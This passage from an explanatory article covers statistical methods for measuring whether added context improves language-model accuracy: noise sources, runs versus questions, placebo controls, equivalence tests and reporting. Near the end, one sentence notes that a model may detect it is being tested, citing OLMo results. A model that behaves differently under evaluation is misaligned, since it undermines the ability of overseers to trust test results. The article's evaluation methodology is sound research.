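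Neither pairing nor averaging helps much alone, because pairing mostly reduces data noise and averaging reduces prediction noise. In comparisons between language models, Wang usually found more prediction noise than data noise, at least at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, data noise was larger on one test, so extra runs would have helped less. Comparing a model with itself, with and without context, should produce even less data noise than comparing two different models, which makes extra runs more worthwhile.

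Khatri seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that more tasks are needed because "adding repeats barely helps". In simulations of the experiment with coding agents, which had 17 tasks and three runs per condition, even a 30-point effect would be detected only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect 80% of the time would take about 120 to 200 tasks. But the same simulations show that going from three runs to ten would raise the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. An improvement that large couldn't happen if nearly all the noise came from differences between tasks.

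A formula reconciles the two. If V is the variance of the true gains across questions, P is the prediction noise in one pair of runs, N is the number of questions and K is the number of runs per question in each arm,

variance of the average gain = V ÷ N + P ÷ (N × K)

More runs shrink only the second part, and more questions shrink both. For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore always at least as good to spread them over more questions. In the invented test used earlier, where context raised the success rate by 20 points on half of the questions, V was 0.01 and P was 0.40. With 4,000 runs per arm, the standard error would be:

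| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 20 | 1.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.0 point |

New questions are only slightly better than repeated runs here, and they can be harder to produce. A new coding task needs a real project and reliable tests, while another run needs only computing time. Khatri's advice suits someone who can easily find more tasks, and Wang's suits someone with a fixed test such as HumanEval.

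Extra runs can replace new questions only if the true gain doesn't vary too much from question to question. In the 200-question example, suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points. About 14 runs per question in each arm would then be enough to detect an average gain of 3 points. With one run per question in each arm, the same test would need 1,650 questions. If the standard deviation were more than about 15 points, no number of runs on those 200 questions would be enough.

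If the company cares only about those exact questions, it can ignore the data noise, and eight runs would be enough. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions that set represents. Most claims about added context are about generalized accuracy, because people want the context to help with questions they haven't asked yet.

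#### When a higher average isn't an improvement

Enough runs can make any difference statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Wang also gives examples in which a large rise in the average adds little. If one model answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another does so 90% of the time, a majority vote over many runs would bring both close to 100%. The same holds for context that makes a model's answers more consistent. If the company can afford repeated runs, it should compare the model's answers with the context to a majority vote of its answers without it.

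In another of Wang's examples, the model with the higher average is the worse choice. One model solves each problem in 10% of attempts, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so their averages are 10% and 50%. But if a program can recognise a correct solution, repeated attempts with the first model will eventually solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half.

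### Several versions of the context

If an added document or instruction helps, the cause may be its particular wording rather than its content. Yang and colleagues mention a remedy from causal inference, which is to vary the wording of the treatment, here the added text, and see whether the effect stays the same.

Suppose the company has five people each write a guide to the same products, and tests each guide on so many questions that chance hardly affects its score. The gains over the placebo are 6, 5, 4, 1 and −1 points. The average is 3, but the gains have a standard deviation of 2.9, so the standard error of the average is 2.9 ÷ √5, or 1.3 points. With only five guides, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −0.6 to 6.6. The company can use the guide that gained 6 points, after checking it on fresh questions, but it would need to test more guides to show that such guides help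 in general.

Choosing between retrieval methods raises the same problem. In the test on Bangladeshi law, one small Gemma model had a context-specific gain of 0.2 points with keyword search and −3.9 points with semantic search. A researcher who tried only one would have reported either no effect or a clear loss, depending on the method.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget between questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score and wording for only 2.7%. The best plan was to add questions until none were left and then add wordings. Running each prompt three times instead made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. On a safety test scored by models, the choice of judge mattered most,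 so adding judges was a better use of the budget. Messing measured scores, not gains. Comparing two arms on the same questions cancels much of the difference in difficulty, so wording and chance will make up a larger share of the remaining noise.

### Showing that context makes no difference

A p-value of 0.42 doesn't show that the context had no effect. The interval in the 200-question example runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9. To claim that the context makes no practical difference, the company needs an equivalence test. It first decides how small an effect it would ignore, say 3 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of more than 3 points and one to rule out a loss of more than 3. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. In the example, that interval runs from −2 to +8, so the data don't support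 the claim. If 19% of verdicts change and the true effect is zero, the company would need about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance of passing both tests.

Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always make the test succeed. Farmanfarmaian set a margin of 5 points in advance to test whether a new prompt layout gave the same accuracy as the old one. The difference was 2.3 points, but the interval reached 6.8, so the test failed. The comparison between data science skills and equally long advice on office supplies had an interval from −2.2 to +3.4, which would have met a margin of 5 points but not one of 3.

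Khatri used equivalence tests to conclude that context files changed the success rate by less than 10 points for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex, but warned that the experiment was too small for a firm claim. The warning is important because a design that detects a 30-point effect only 57% of the time has a standard error of about 14 points, which implies an interval of about 27 points on either side, wider than either bound. The simulations may have assumed more noise than the real data contained, or the bootstrap may have understated the noise because it drew on only 15 to 17 tasks.

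### What to report

The report should compare the real context with both the baseline and the placebo, giving all four cells of the table of right and wrong answers for each comparison. Each net gain needs an uncertainty interval, and the main comparison should be the one chosen in advance. The report should include results for every version of the context tested, not only the best. It should also show how much the context lowered the success rate on the questions it harmed most, using separate runs to choose those questions and to measure the harm. An average gain of 3 points may not be acceptable if the context makes the model fail on safety warnings it used to get right.

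The experiment should also measure token use and running time. The data science skills made the input about 4.5 times as long and brought no measurable gain. But longer inputs don't always take longer to process. With four wrong attempts in the prompt, Farmanfarmaian's model used an average of 18,722 input tokens and 1,737 output tokens. Without them, it used 218 and 8,310. In a separate timing test, the median run took 14 seconds with the attempts and 56 without them, not counting the time needed to produce the attempts.

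A context can beat both the baseline and the placebo and still be a poor choice if a method that uses less compute works as well. When at least two of the four attempts were correct, showing the attempts to the model raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 88.7%. Taking the most common answer among the four scored 96.0% without running the model again, though the difference between 88.7% and 96.0% could be luck.

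### Imperfect placebos and real use

No text is completely inert, so the measured effect of the content depends on which placebo the experimenter chose. Yu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical questions. It scored 5.9 points higher with a stronger model's explanations than with blank spaces, 8.6 higher than with paraphrased sentences and 9.0 higher than with repeated ones. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the differences were 8.4, 8.1 and 8.2 points. Using at least two kinds of placebo shows whether the choice matters for a given model.

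A harmful placebo makes the real context look better than it is. Farmanfarmaian also gave the model, as context, attempts at unrelated problems, matched for length. This lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points compared with solving the problem afresh, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers belonged to one of the unrelated problems. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with wrong attempts at the right problem than with this placebo, a difference that could be due to chance, but it was still lower than with no attempts. A placebo that happens to contain something useful can make the real context look worse than it is, so the experiment needs both a baseline and a placebo.

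A benefit found in a test may also fail to appear in practice. Customers may ask vaguer questions than those in the test, or the search engine may find worse passages. The model may also detect that it is being tested, as the results for OLMo suggest. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft guidance on evaluation, mentions a growing number of reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

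The company can check this by continuing the experiment after it starts using the context. It could leave the passages out of a random 5% of real requests and compare the results with the rest. Each request would be answered only with or only without the passages, so the comparison would need many more requests than a paired test. But a busy service receives plenty, and they are the requests the context is meant to help with.
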